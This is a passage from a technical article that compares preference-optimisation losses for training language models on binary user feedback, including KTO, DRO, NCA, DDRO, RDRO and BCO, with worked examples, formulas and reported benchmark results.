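The log-odds aren't the only reasonable reward. Suppose someone samples from the reference model until a user approves, and keeps only the approved response. The result follows the distribution of good responses,

$$p^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,q(y'\mid x)}.$$

In the example, the numerators 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02 add up to 0.62, the overall share of good responses. Dividing each by 0.62 gives 0.726, 0.242 and 0.032. The resulting distribution is also a tilted reference model, with $\log q$ as the reward and beta equal to 1. A method that gives good labels a reward of 1 and bad labels a reward of 0 has *q* itself as its average reward, and leads to yet another policy.

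| Reward of a response | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 62% |
| $q$ | 0.632, 0.254, 0.114 | 71% |
| $\log q$ (distribution of good responses) | 0.726, 0.242, 0.032 | 78% |
| $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ (log-odds) | 0.933, 0.062, 0.005 | 87% |

*Policies for the three-response example with beta at 1.*

Some of these differences are only in strength. Lowering beta to 0.18 would make the policy for *q* identical to the one for the log-odds, because both rewards happen to be evenly spaced here. No value of beta does that for $\log q$, because $\log q$ falls nearly three times as far when *q* drops from 50% to 10% as when it drops from 90% to 50%.

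If users always approve of A, its log-odds are infinite and the classifier has no finite target to fit, although the distribution of good responses is still well defined. Real datasets are much like this, because most responses occur once and have one label. The scores stay finite only because training stops early and the model treats similar responses similarly.

Unlike the log-odds, the distribution of good responses depends on who wrote them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* reports results from plain fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the better responses in two datasets. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.1% to 23.0% with responses from a stronger model, but fell to 9.8% with those from UltraFeedback, which the paper describes as much lower in quality than the model's own.

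Plain fine-tuning on good responses doesn't need the normalising constant. *GIST* (2026), a method for selecting training data, uses a more general version of this idea, in which a model can fit any target distribution by imitating sampled responses, each weighted in proportion to its target probability divided by its sampling probability. An error in the constant multiplies the weights of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, which changes how much the prompt counts in training but not which policy is best for that prompt. However, the weights can't be negative, so a bad response can only be given little or no weight. Methods that directly lower the probability of bad responses have to deal with the constant in some other way.

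### Learning the constant

Richemond and colleagues train a second network to predict it. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), starts from the equation that links reward and best policy, and minimises the squared error in it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The network's output $V(x)$, called the value of the prompt, estimates $\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy and the value can be trained separately because the requirement that probabilities sum to one makes them consistent at the optimum. If the error is zero for every response, the policy must be $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-V)/\beta}$, which is a probability distribution only when $V=\beta\log Z$. Random labels don't change this optimum, and the fitted reward is $q$, as in the second row of the table. They do add $q(1-q)$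 to the average squared error, which no policy can remove.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a value estimate from the reward reduces noise without changing the average update. Here it changes the average update, because the responses come from a fixed dataset rather than the current policy. An inaccurate value network therefore biases the policy.

The proof assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can write. With one labeled response per prompt, a flexible value network could memorise each prompt's label and bring the loss to zero while the policy remained a copy of the reference model. DRO works on such data only if the network can't memorise the labels and has to learn which kinds of prompt tend to get good responses.

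Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5, an older family of Google language models. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged DRO's responses better than KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. But DRO was trained on the graded scores, while KTO was trained on less informative binary labels, which depended on whether a score was above its batch's average. So we can't tell from this result which method is better when only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are available.

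In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on the constant, DRO beat the initial model in 72.1% of comparisons with a single value for the whole batch and in 76.6% with multiple values. This fits the argument for a separate constant per prompt, but the paper also describes the multiple values as one per token, so the comparison may test more than the effect of a per-prompt constant.

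Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, found that DRO moved Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B very far from their reference models. They used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for every method, twenty times the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO, which may explain part of the drift. Their method drops the value network and estimates the normalizing constant from the scored responses to each prompt. As printed, their formula sums $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ over the scored responses alone. A policy that fits it exactly would produce only those responses, and with one response per prompt it would always produce that response, whatever its score. When they kept only a quarter of UltraFeedback's responses, or about one per prompt, the rate at which GPT-4o preferred their Mistral-7B model to one trained with ordinary fine-tuning fell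 from 88.6% to 85.1%.

### Choosing a reward with a known constant

QRPO, the method in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, makes $Z(x)$ a known constant by using ranks as rewards. $Z(x)$ is an average, $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, so it depends only on how the rewards are distributed. For ordinary rewards, estimating it from samples is impractical because rare, very high rewards dominate the average. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

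Ranks avoid this problem, but the method still has to estimate the rank of each training response. For each prompt, it samples between 1 and 20 responses from the reference model, scores them and counts how many score no higher than the training response. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, more samples kept improving the results. One to three samples were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model, because nearly all of them outranked the reference model's responses.

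The new reward also changes the target. QRPO's best policy resembles sampling $1/\beta+1$ responses from the reference model and keeping the best one, or 11 responses when $\beta = 0.1$.

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO raised the average reward from 20.9% to 32.7%. Fine-tuning on correct programs alone lowered it to 18.8%, so the less successful programs evidently carried useful information. But this reward is graded. When binary labels create ties, the constant depends on each prompt's share of bad responses, so QRPO has to estimate it from samples.

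### Classifying against the reference model

The constant also disappears if the classifier learns to distinguish the target distribution from the reference model instead of good responses from bad ones. This is noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique for fitting a distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models under the name NCA.

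If each response is drawn from either the target $\pi^*$ or the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with equal probability, the chance that a given response came from the target is $\pi^*/(\pi^*+\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the log-odds are $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A policy whose log-ratio to the reference model equals these log-odds is $\pi^*$ itself, which already sums to one, so the threshold is zero on every prompt.

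Nobody can draw samples from the target, so NCA reweights scored responses to imitate them. For *K* responses to a prompt, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i))+\frac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_i))\right],$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the scores count. Each response appears once as a sample from the target, with a weight that depends on its score, and once as a sample from the reference model. With only one response, both weights are 1 and the loss is lowest at an implied reward of zero, whatever the score. NCA therefore can't learn from a lone thumbs-up. The argument about sums also holds only for the bare log-ratio. Chen and colleagues multiply it by beta in practice, and unless beta is 1, the ideal scores no longer match a valid policy.

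When trained on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt from various models, NCA scored 7.52 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, and KTO scored 7.12. KTO did better on AlpacaEval, with 91.9% to NCA's 90.3%. Training on all four responses instead of two raised NCA's MT-Bench score by 0.2 points out of 10.

### Estimating the ratio of bad to good

Density-ratio methods carry the idea over to good-or-bad labels and choose $p^+$, the distribution of good responses, as the target. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, begin by splitting the reference model's output into a good part and a bad part:

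$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\alpha\,p^+(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,p^-(y\mid x).$$

Here $p^-$ is the distribution of bad responses and $\alpha$ is the share of good ones. If the reference model wrote the labeled responses, the split is true by definition for each prompt separately. Higuchi and Suzuki's method, DDRO, also assumes that $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt. This is a strong assumption, since in the earlier example $\alpha$ is 0.62 on the easy prompt and 0.28 on the hard one. Because $p^+=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,q/\alpha$, $\alpha$ is also the normalising constant in another form, so DDRO assumes a common constant, much as a batch-wide threshold does.

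Given $\alpha$, the split determines the ratio of bad to good, $p^-/p^+$, from the reference model and $p^+$ alone. DDRO puts the policy in the place of $p^+$,

$$g_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}-\alpha\right),$$

and uses $-\log g_\theta$ as the score in a logistic loss:

$$\ell_{\text{good}}=\log(1+g_\theta),\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=\log(1+1/g_\theta).$$

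At the start of training, the ratio is 1 for every response. At the optimum it is 0.18 for A, 1.63 for B and 14.7 for C, and the policy equals $p^+$.

The ratio has no upper limit. It can reach the millions for a response that is common among the bad ones and almost absent among the good ones. At the other end, $g_\theta$ reaches zero when the policy makes a response $1/\alpha$ times as probable as the reference model does, and the loss for a bad label becomes infinite. For A, this happens at a probability of 0.81, not far above the correct 0.73.

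Higuchi and Suzuki removed spikes in the gradient during training by passing each example's loss through $\log\sigma$, which flattens large values. They also added a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but left it out of the gradient, so it has no effect on the updates.

The flattened loss has a different optimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives $g=(2k-1)/(2-k)$, where *k* is the true ratio of bad to good. This is positive and finite only when *k* is between one half and 2. The loss pushes any response with a higher ratio towards zero probability, and any response with a lower ratio towards the limit of $1/\alpha$ times its reference probability. In the example, the best policy changes from 0.726, 0.242 and 0.032 to 0.806, 0.194 and 0, so it never writes C even though users approve of C one time in ten.

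Higuchi and Suzuki tested the flattened version on an UltraFeedback subset with one labeled response per prompt. They trained four models, of which LLaMA 7B was the largest:

| Test | KTO | BCO | DDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 32.1 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.9 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 28.8 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 17.0 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
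| AlpacaEval (open-ended chat, length-corrected) | 66.4 | 51.1 | 52.8 |

*Scores in percent for LLaMA 7B, from Higuchi and Suzuki.*

DDRO and BCO score similarly on everything but mathematics. KTO's advantage in chat is almost 14 points here and at least 13 on each of the smaller models, though the paper describes it as slight. KTO also used ten times DDRO's learning rate, in line with its inventors' advice, so the methods may differ partly in how far each moved the model from its starting point.

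### A ratio with an upper limit

In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) keep DDRO's target and its assumption about $\alpha$ but compare with the reference model, as NCA does. Their method, RDRO, estimates $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This ratio can't exceed $1/\alpha$ because good responses make up a share $\alpha$ of the reference model's output.

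Write *T* for the log-ratio, without beta. A logistic classifier that separates good responses from reference responses has the loss

$$\mathbb E_{p^+}\big[\log(1+e^{-T})\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{T})\big].$$

The second average would normally require samples from the reference model. RDRO builds it from the labeled data instead, as $\alpha$ times the average over good responses plus $1-\alpha$ times the average over bad ones. Collecting terms gives a loss for each kind of label:

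$$\ell_{\text{good}}=(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{T})-T,\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{T}).$$

A good response counts here both as an example of the target and as part of the reference model's output. The derivative of its loss is $(1+\alpha)\sigma(T)-1$, which changes from negative to positive when the policy makes the response $1/\alpha$ times as probable as the reference model does. Training therefore raises the response's probability up to that point and lowers it beyond. For a bad response, the derivative is $(1-\alpha)\sigma(T)$, which approaches zero as the response becomes improbable. Because both derivatives are bounded, no single example can have unlimited weight, so the loss needs no flattening.

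In the example, the correct ratios are 1.45 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.16 for C, all below the limit of 1.61. If $\alpha$ is set to 0.5 instead of the true 0.62, the ideal scores imply probabilities that add up to 1.10. The best valid policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.761, 0.215 and 0.025. This error is moderate, and more data does not remove it.

The limit is very tight for real text. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the probability of a good response can at most double, which is a log-ratio of 0.69 for the whole text. The logistic loss with a beta of 0.1 can require an increase by a factor in the billions. If the reference model wrote the data, doubling is enough to reach the target, because discarding a bad half of the model's output can at most double the probability of the rest. But if other models wrote the good responses, as in UltraFeedback, the reference model might hardly ever produce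 them, and their probability would still be tiny after doubling.

### What the consistency proofs promise

Both papers prove that their methods are statistically consistent, meaning that the policy converges to $p^+$ as the data grow. They contrast this with DPO, which relies on the Bradley-Terry model and can't represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). DDRO and RDRO don't assume such a model, but labels on single responses can't record circular preferences anyway. The logistic classifier doesn't need a preference model to learn the log-odds either. With a correct threshold for every prompt, it would also be consistent, but its policy would converge to a different distribution.

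Plain fine-tuning on good responses also converges to $p^+$, and it doesn't require the same $\alpha$ for every prompt. Consistency alone is therefore no reason to prefer DDRO or RDRO. They may do better when data are limited because they also use bad responses, but neither paper's results include fine-tuning on the good responses alone.

For a finite dataset, the proofs give upper bounds on the error of DDRO and RDRO. Both shrink with the square root of the number of examples, but DDRO's contains the factor $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the probability of the least likely good response. The reference model gave the earlier wedding email a log-probability of −45, which with $\alpha$ at 0.5 would make this factor larger than $10^{38}$. RDRO's bound has $1/\alpha$ instead, and Takahashi and colleagues rightly call it much tighter. It is still uninformative for long texts, because it limits squared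 differences between probabilities. For example, a policy that gave the email twice its correct probability would have a squared error of less than $10^{-38}$ on it.

### RDRO in practice

Takahashi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on two datasets, with three random seeds for each run. One was the same UltraFeedback subset, with 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses. The other, MIX-14K, came from splitting preference pairs, so each prompt has one good and one bad response.

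| Dataset | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback subset | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UltraFeedback subset | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UltraFeedback subset | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |

*Length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in percent, from Takahashi and colleagues.*

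RDRO's lead over DDRO is small on the UltraFeedback subset and disappears on MIX-14K. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both labels for every prompt makes the task easier for all methods.

KTO's results warrant more caution. All methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a tenth of what KTO's inventors recommend. On BBH, the reasoning test, Llama 8B scored 19.0% after KTO training on the UltraFeedback subset but 66.8% after training on MIX-14K. With RDRO, it scored about 70% in both cases. KTO's low score on one dataset looks more like a failed run than the effect of a slightly worse target.

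The training curves are consistent with the analysis of the flattened loss. DDRO had small gradients but moved far from the reference model on both good and bad responses. RDRO had larger gradients, but its log-ratios changed less.

Takahashi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the share of good labels in each dataset, which was 0.39 for the UltraFeedback subset and 0.5 for MIX-14K. The MIX-14K share is one half because the data came from pairs, so it doesn't reflect the quality of the reference model's own responses. The choice of $\alpha$ seems to matter little, since at every value they tried, RDRO beat DDRO on the UltraFeedback subset and performed about as well on MIX-14K. They acknowledge that the true share may vary between prompts in both datasets, and suggest that a small additional model could estimate it for each prompt.

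## Logistic loss or a loss that levels off

KTO differs from logistic regression in more than its threshold, because its loss has an upper limit. With the threshold $\delta=\beta\hat z_0$, Ethayarajh and colleagues minimise

$$\ell_{\text{good}}=\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta-\delta)\big),\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=\lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\delta-\hat r_\theta)\big).$$

The class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. The sigmoid in each formula is the probability *c* that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so KTO's loss is $1-c$ and the logistic loss is $-\log c$. If *c* falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the logistic loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the sigmoid loss only rises from 0.99 to 0.9999.

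### What remains of prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky offered people gambles and asked what certain sum they would consider equally good. To describe the answers, they proposed a value function for gains and losses of size *g*, measured from the reference point:

$$v(\text{gain of } g)=g^{a},\qquad v(\text{loss of } g)=-\lambda\,g^{a}.$$

The median values were 0.88 for *a* and 2.25 for $\lambda$. A gain of \$100 then has a value of 58 and a loss of \$100 has a value of −129. This larger response to losses is loss aversion. Doubling the gain to \$200 multiplies its value by only 1.84, because sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point.

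KTO treats the log-ratio as the outcome and keeps the reference point as the threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Kahneman and Tversky's power function with a sigmoid because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten with distance from the reference point, but the sigmoid flattens far more. Between 1 and 10 units away, the slope of the power function falls by 24%, while that of the sigmoid falls by a factor of about 4,300. The power function also has no upper limit. KTO's loss is therefore nearly flat at extreme scores because of the sigmoid, and this flatness has little to do with Kahneman and Tversky's measurements.

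The class weights are equal by default, so loss aversion is optional. The weights also depend on the label, whereas in prospect theory they depend on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. A good response therefore keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its reward is below the threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that labels match gains and losses once training has converged, with every good response above the threshold and every bad one below it.

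Prospect theory doesn't settle the shape of the loss function either. Ethayarajh and colleagues count DPO among their "human-aware losses", although its value function, $\log\sigma$, keeps falling steeply as losses grow. They point out that a minority of people are risk-averse about losses as well as gains, which gives a curve like this. They also think people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. The argument for the sigmoid therefore has to be based on how well it trains models.

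### How much each example counts

The derivative of $\sigma(s)$ is $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. With $p=\sigma(\hat r_\theta-\delta)$ as the probability that a response is good, and the threshold again held constant during the update, the gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{good}}=-\lambda_D\,p(1-p)\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{bad}}=\lambda_U\,p(1-p)\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

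The logistic loss has the factor $1-p$ for a good response and $p$ for a bad one. KTO multiplies that factor by *c*, the probability the classifier gives to the example's label, so an example counts for less when that probability is low.

| Reward of a good response minus threshold | Logistic factor | Sigmoid factor |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (badly misclassified) | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
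| 0 (borderline) | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 (easy) | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |

*Gradient factors with equal class weights. For a bad response, the signs in the first column are reversed.*

Easy examples have almost no influence under either loss. Compared with a borderline example, a badly misclassified one has twice the influence under the logistic loss but only a thirty-eighth of the influence under the sigmoid loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* credits BCO with "informative gradients across samples", which is true for misclassified examples but not for easy ones.

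KTO's factor depends on a response's distance from the threshold, not on whether the classifier was right. Under KTO's sigmoid loss, a threshold that is too high therefore reduces the weight of every response far below it, whatever the label, whereas under the logistic loss it shifts weight from bad responses to good ones.

At the start of training, the choice of loss hardly matters. Every reward is zero, so with a threshold of zero, every example has a factor of 0.5 under the logistic loss and 0.25 under the loss that levels off. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel this constant difference because they divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients. The two losses weight examples differently only once the rewards spread out.

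With the sigmoid loss, a response that ends up far on the wrong side of the threshold can stay there for a long time. Suppose each update moved a good response's reward by a small amount proportional to the gradient factor, and no other example affected it. Raising the reward from 5 below the threshold to the threshold would then take about 26 times as many updates with the sigmoid loss as with the logistic loss. In a real model, similar examples would help, because they share the same parameters.

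Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's influence on KTO vanishes as its reward goes to plus or minus infinity. They consider this useful because a very low reward for a "good" response may mean that the label is wrong. But they concede that KTO could also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, and so underfit complex data. In that case, they suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data. For example, if a good response's log-ratio is 50 below the reference point, a beta of 0.1 gives it a score of −5 and a factor of 0.0066. A beta of 0.01 gives it a score of −0.5 and a factor of 0.235, almost the same as a borderline example's.

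Using the exact KL divergence as the reference point would limit the problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works out KTO for a classifier with two outcomes that are equally likely under the reference model. If the policy gives an outcome probability *p*, its log-ratio minus the exact KL divergence is $(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At *p* = 0.99 this is only 0.046, so an undesirable outcome that the policy produces almost every time is still close to the threshold and gets nearly the full weight. KTO's estimate for language models doesn't have this effect, because it uses mismatched responses instead of the ones the policy is likely to produce.

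### The sigmoid loss has no finite target

With unlimited labels, the logistic loss is lowest when a response's score equals the log-odds of a thumbs-up. If users approve of a response with probability *q*, its average sigmoid loss with equal class weights is

$$q\,(1-\sigma(s))+(1-q)\,\sigma(s)=q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(s).$$

This keeps falling as the score rises if *q* is above one half, and as the score falls if *q* is below one half. The loss therefore depends on the approval rate only through the size and direction of the push, and no finite score is best unless users are evenly split. (Unequal class weights move the cut-off away from one half.)

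In the earlier example, users approved of responses A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. With a threshold of zero, the policy that minimises the sigmoid loss writes A every time, whatever the value of beta. The log-odds policy with beta at 1 would write A 93% of the time and B or C otherwise. In KTO, beta affects how soon scores level off, and thus how far the policy moves before training ends, but in this example it doesn't affect which policy minimises the loss.

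### KTO's own test of the shape

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried two other value functions in KTO, again training Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass through UltraFeedback. One was $\log\sigma$, which makes the loss logistic but keeps KTO's threshold. The other was a straight line, which gives every example the same weight throughout training.

| Test | KTO (sigmoid) | Log-sigmoid | Linear | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
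| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.5 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 52.6 | 43.2 | 6.1 | 44.1 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 36.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in open-ended chat) | 12.5 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.9 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

*Scores in percent, from Ethayarajh and colleagues.*

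The log-sigmoid variant lost 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, but gained 5.4 on TydiQA. The linear variant collapsed to 6.1% on BBH, which is below chance on many of the test's multiple-choice tasks, so the model probably failed to give answers in the expected form. A linear loss keeps lowering the probability of bad responses however improbable they already are, which could well damage a model in this way.

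The 11-point gap on GSM8K is uncertain. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. With a sample that size, the gap is only a little over two standard errors. The variants also used KTO's settings, and BBH scores are sensitive to those. Raising the weight on good examples by a third, while keeping the sigmoid, lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points.

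### Why BCO's results point the other way

Jung and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with BCO's logistic loss and moving threshold ahead of KTO. But the logistic loss did about as well as DPO in both papers, with the log-sigmoid variant in the ablation above within 2.5 points of DPO on every test and BCO close to DPO in most settings. The results differ for KTO, which beat DPO in one paper and lost to it in the other.

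BCO changes both the threshold and the shape of the loss, so either could explain its lead over KTO. The threshold looks more important, because KTO and the plain logistic loss have different shapes but both kept the policy much closer to the reference model than BCO did. The log-sigmoid variant in the KTO paper used KTO's threshold, which can't go below zero, so that experiment didn't test a sigmoid or logistic loss with BCO's threshold.

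The learning rate is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Jung and colleagues gave KTO the same rate as every other method, although Ethayarajh and colleagues, who invented KTO, recommend a higher one. But Ethayarajh and colleagues report that they also used DPO's default rate for all methods unless they stated otherwise, and KTO still won. They used RMSProp and batches of 32 examples. In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues used AdamW and batches of 64, which means half as many updates for the same amount of data. Neither paper tuned the rate separately for each loss shape.

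The starting models also differed. Unlike Zephyr-β-SFT, Jung and colleagues' models had already learned to imitate the preferred responses, so most of their remaining progress had to come from making bad responses less probable. KTO's clipped threshold hinders that, while BCO's threshold does not. This would explain why KTO did worse in Jung and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the starting model.

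### Comparisons with tuned settings

Guo and colleagues saw KTO deteriorate during a single run. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, with beta set to 0.1 on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. By the end, the average response had grown from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens, and the win rate, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, had dropped by 6.64%.

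Guo and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid causes the problem. Updates on early examples can lower the probability of good responses that come later in the data. By the time training reaches those responses, their rewards may be so far below the threshold that KTO barely raises them again, whereas the logistic loss would still give them almost full weight. They didn't test this hypothesis by changing only the shape of the loss.

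Lowering beta removed much of the problem. In a search over beta values on Anthropic-HH, KTO did best at 0.03, and both KTO and NCA, which uses logistic terms, clearly beat DPO. In a similar search with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, KTO and NCA performed almost equally well in chat, with length-corrected win rates of 17.4% and 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2. NCA scored higher on ARC, a set of school science questions, with 58.6% to KTO's 55.4%.

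*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing the effect of the loss's shape. It includes both NCA and APO-Zero, whose loss is KTO's with a threshold of zero and equal class weights. The researchers tuned each method over at least six values of beta and up to four learning rates. On Reddit post summarization with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, APO-Zero won 92.6% of comparisons and NCA won 91.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.3% with APO-Zero and 15.1% with NCA, with overlapping confidence intervals.

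Neither shape has a clear advantage here, but NCA isn't a pure logistic loss because it also treats each good response as a sample from the reference model. With two responses per prompt, it therefore starts lowering a good response's probability once that response's implied reward passes 0.69.

The tuned values of beta may explain why the results are so close. APO-Zero did best on the 8-billion-parameter model with beta at 0.003. At that value, a good response would need a log-ratio of about −1,670 to have a score of −5, compared with −50 when beta is 0.1. Few responses of ordinary length are likely to have log-ratios that low, so most scores probably stay in the range where the two losses weight examples similarly. APO-Zero's best learning rate was $3\times10^{-7}$, less than a third of DPO's. The advice for KTO, which starts from a much higher beta, is to use a higher rate than DPO's.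 The best rate evidently depends on beta, so an experiment that fixes both can favor either loss.

### Other shapes

Guo and colleagues' own method, PRO, goes in the opposite direction from KTO and gives badly misclassified responses extra weight. For a single labeled response, its loss in practice is

$$-s\,\hat r_\theta+\alpha\,h(\hat r_\theta),$$

where *s* is +½ for a good label and −½ for a bad one when the classes are balanced, and *h* is the symmetric penalty from the earlier split of the logistic loss. If $\alpha$ (here a penalty strength) is 1, this is exactly the logistic loss with a threshold of zero. Guo and colleagues use 2.5. A good response then has a gradient factor of 0.5 at a reward of zero and 1.73 at a reward of −5. The factor reaches zero at a reward of 0.85, and above that the update lowers the response's probability. They prove that a sufficiently large $\alpha$ guarantees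 a finite optimum, which neither the logistic nor the sigmoid loss has when each response carries a single label.

In the Mistral-7B experiment, PRO reached 20.5% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than KTO and NCA. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, PRO scored 30.1%, against 25.7% for KTO and 26.4% for NCA. Part of this lead may come from having a second setting to tune, $\alpha$, which controls the penalty separately from $\beta$.

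Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a sharp cut-off with a sigmoid. Their loss applies to the difference $\Delta$ between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, without a reference model:

$$\max(0,\,1.5-\Delta)\cdot\sigma\big(-2.5\,(\Delta-1)\big).$$

Once the preferred response leads by 1.5, the loss is exactly zero, so the pair no longer affects this term. For pairs in the wrong order, the sigmoid is close to 1 and the loss grows linearly, much like the logistic loss. Separate terms keep the preferred response probable and keep the rejected response's tokens from becoming too improbable. Afanasyev and Iov compared the method with DPO and SimPO, which also uses pairs, but not with KTO or BCO. A version for single labels would need a threshold in place of the second response.

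## Unequal numbers of good and bad examples

User feedback usually contains fewer good labels than bad ones. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. Political scientists and epidemiologists have long fitted logistic regressions to data this unbalanced. A simple correction is usually enough for those regressions, but it works less well when the classifier is a language model.

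### The ratio shifts the intercept

Logistic regression models the log-odds of an outcome as a constant, called the intercept, plus a weighted sum of the example's features. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of good and bad examples and discards nine out of ten good ones at random. For every kind of response, the number of good labels falls to a tenth and the number of bad labels stays the same, so the odds of a good label also fall to a tenth. On the log scale, this subtracts 2.30 from every response's log-odds. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, give the general rule:

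$$\text{log-odds in the sample}=\text{log-odds in the full data}+\log\frac{a_{\text{good}}}{a_{\text{bad}}},$$

where $a_{\text{good}}$ and $a_{\text{bad}}$ are the fractions of each class that the developer keeps. Only the intercept changes. A statistician can therefore fit the model to the lopsided sample, subtract the known constant and recover the model for the full data.

The same rule lets researchers discard most examples of a common class. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which are for pairs at war. They show that keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs loses little precision. An example adds information in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is its predicted probability of belonging to the rare class. This is close to zero for most peaceful pairs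 and usually larger for the wars. Similarly, a developer with few thumbs-up would typically learn more from an additional thumbs-up than from an additional thumbs-down.

The correction is exact only if the model can represent the true log-odds. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the regression assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, even after the correction. The estimates differ because logistic regression gives the most weight to cases whose probability is near one half, and changing the ratio of sick to healthy people changes which cases those are. A language model with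 one threshold for many prompts can't represent the true log-odds either, so the ratio of good to bad labels may affect what it learns even after a correction.

### When the threshold can't move

In the classifier built from a policy, the intercept is the negative of the threshold. If good labels become ten times rarer, raising the threshold by 2.30 leaves the target policy unchanged.

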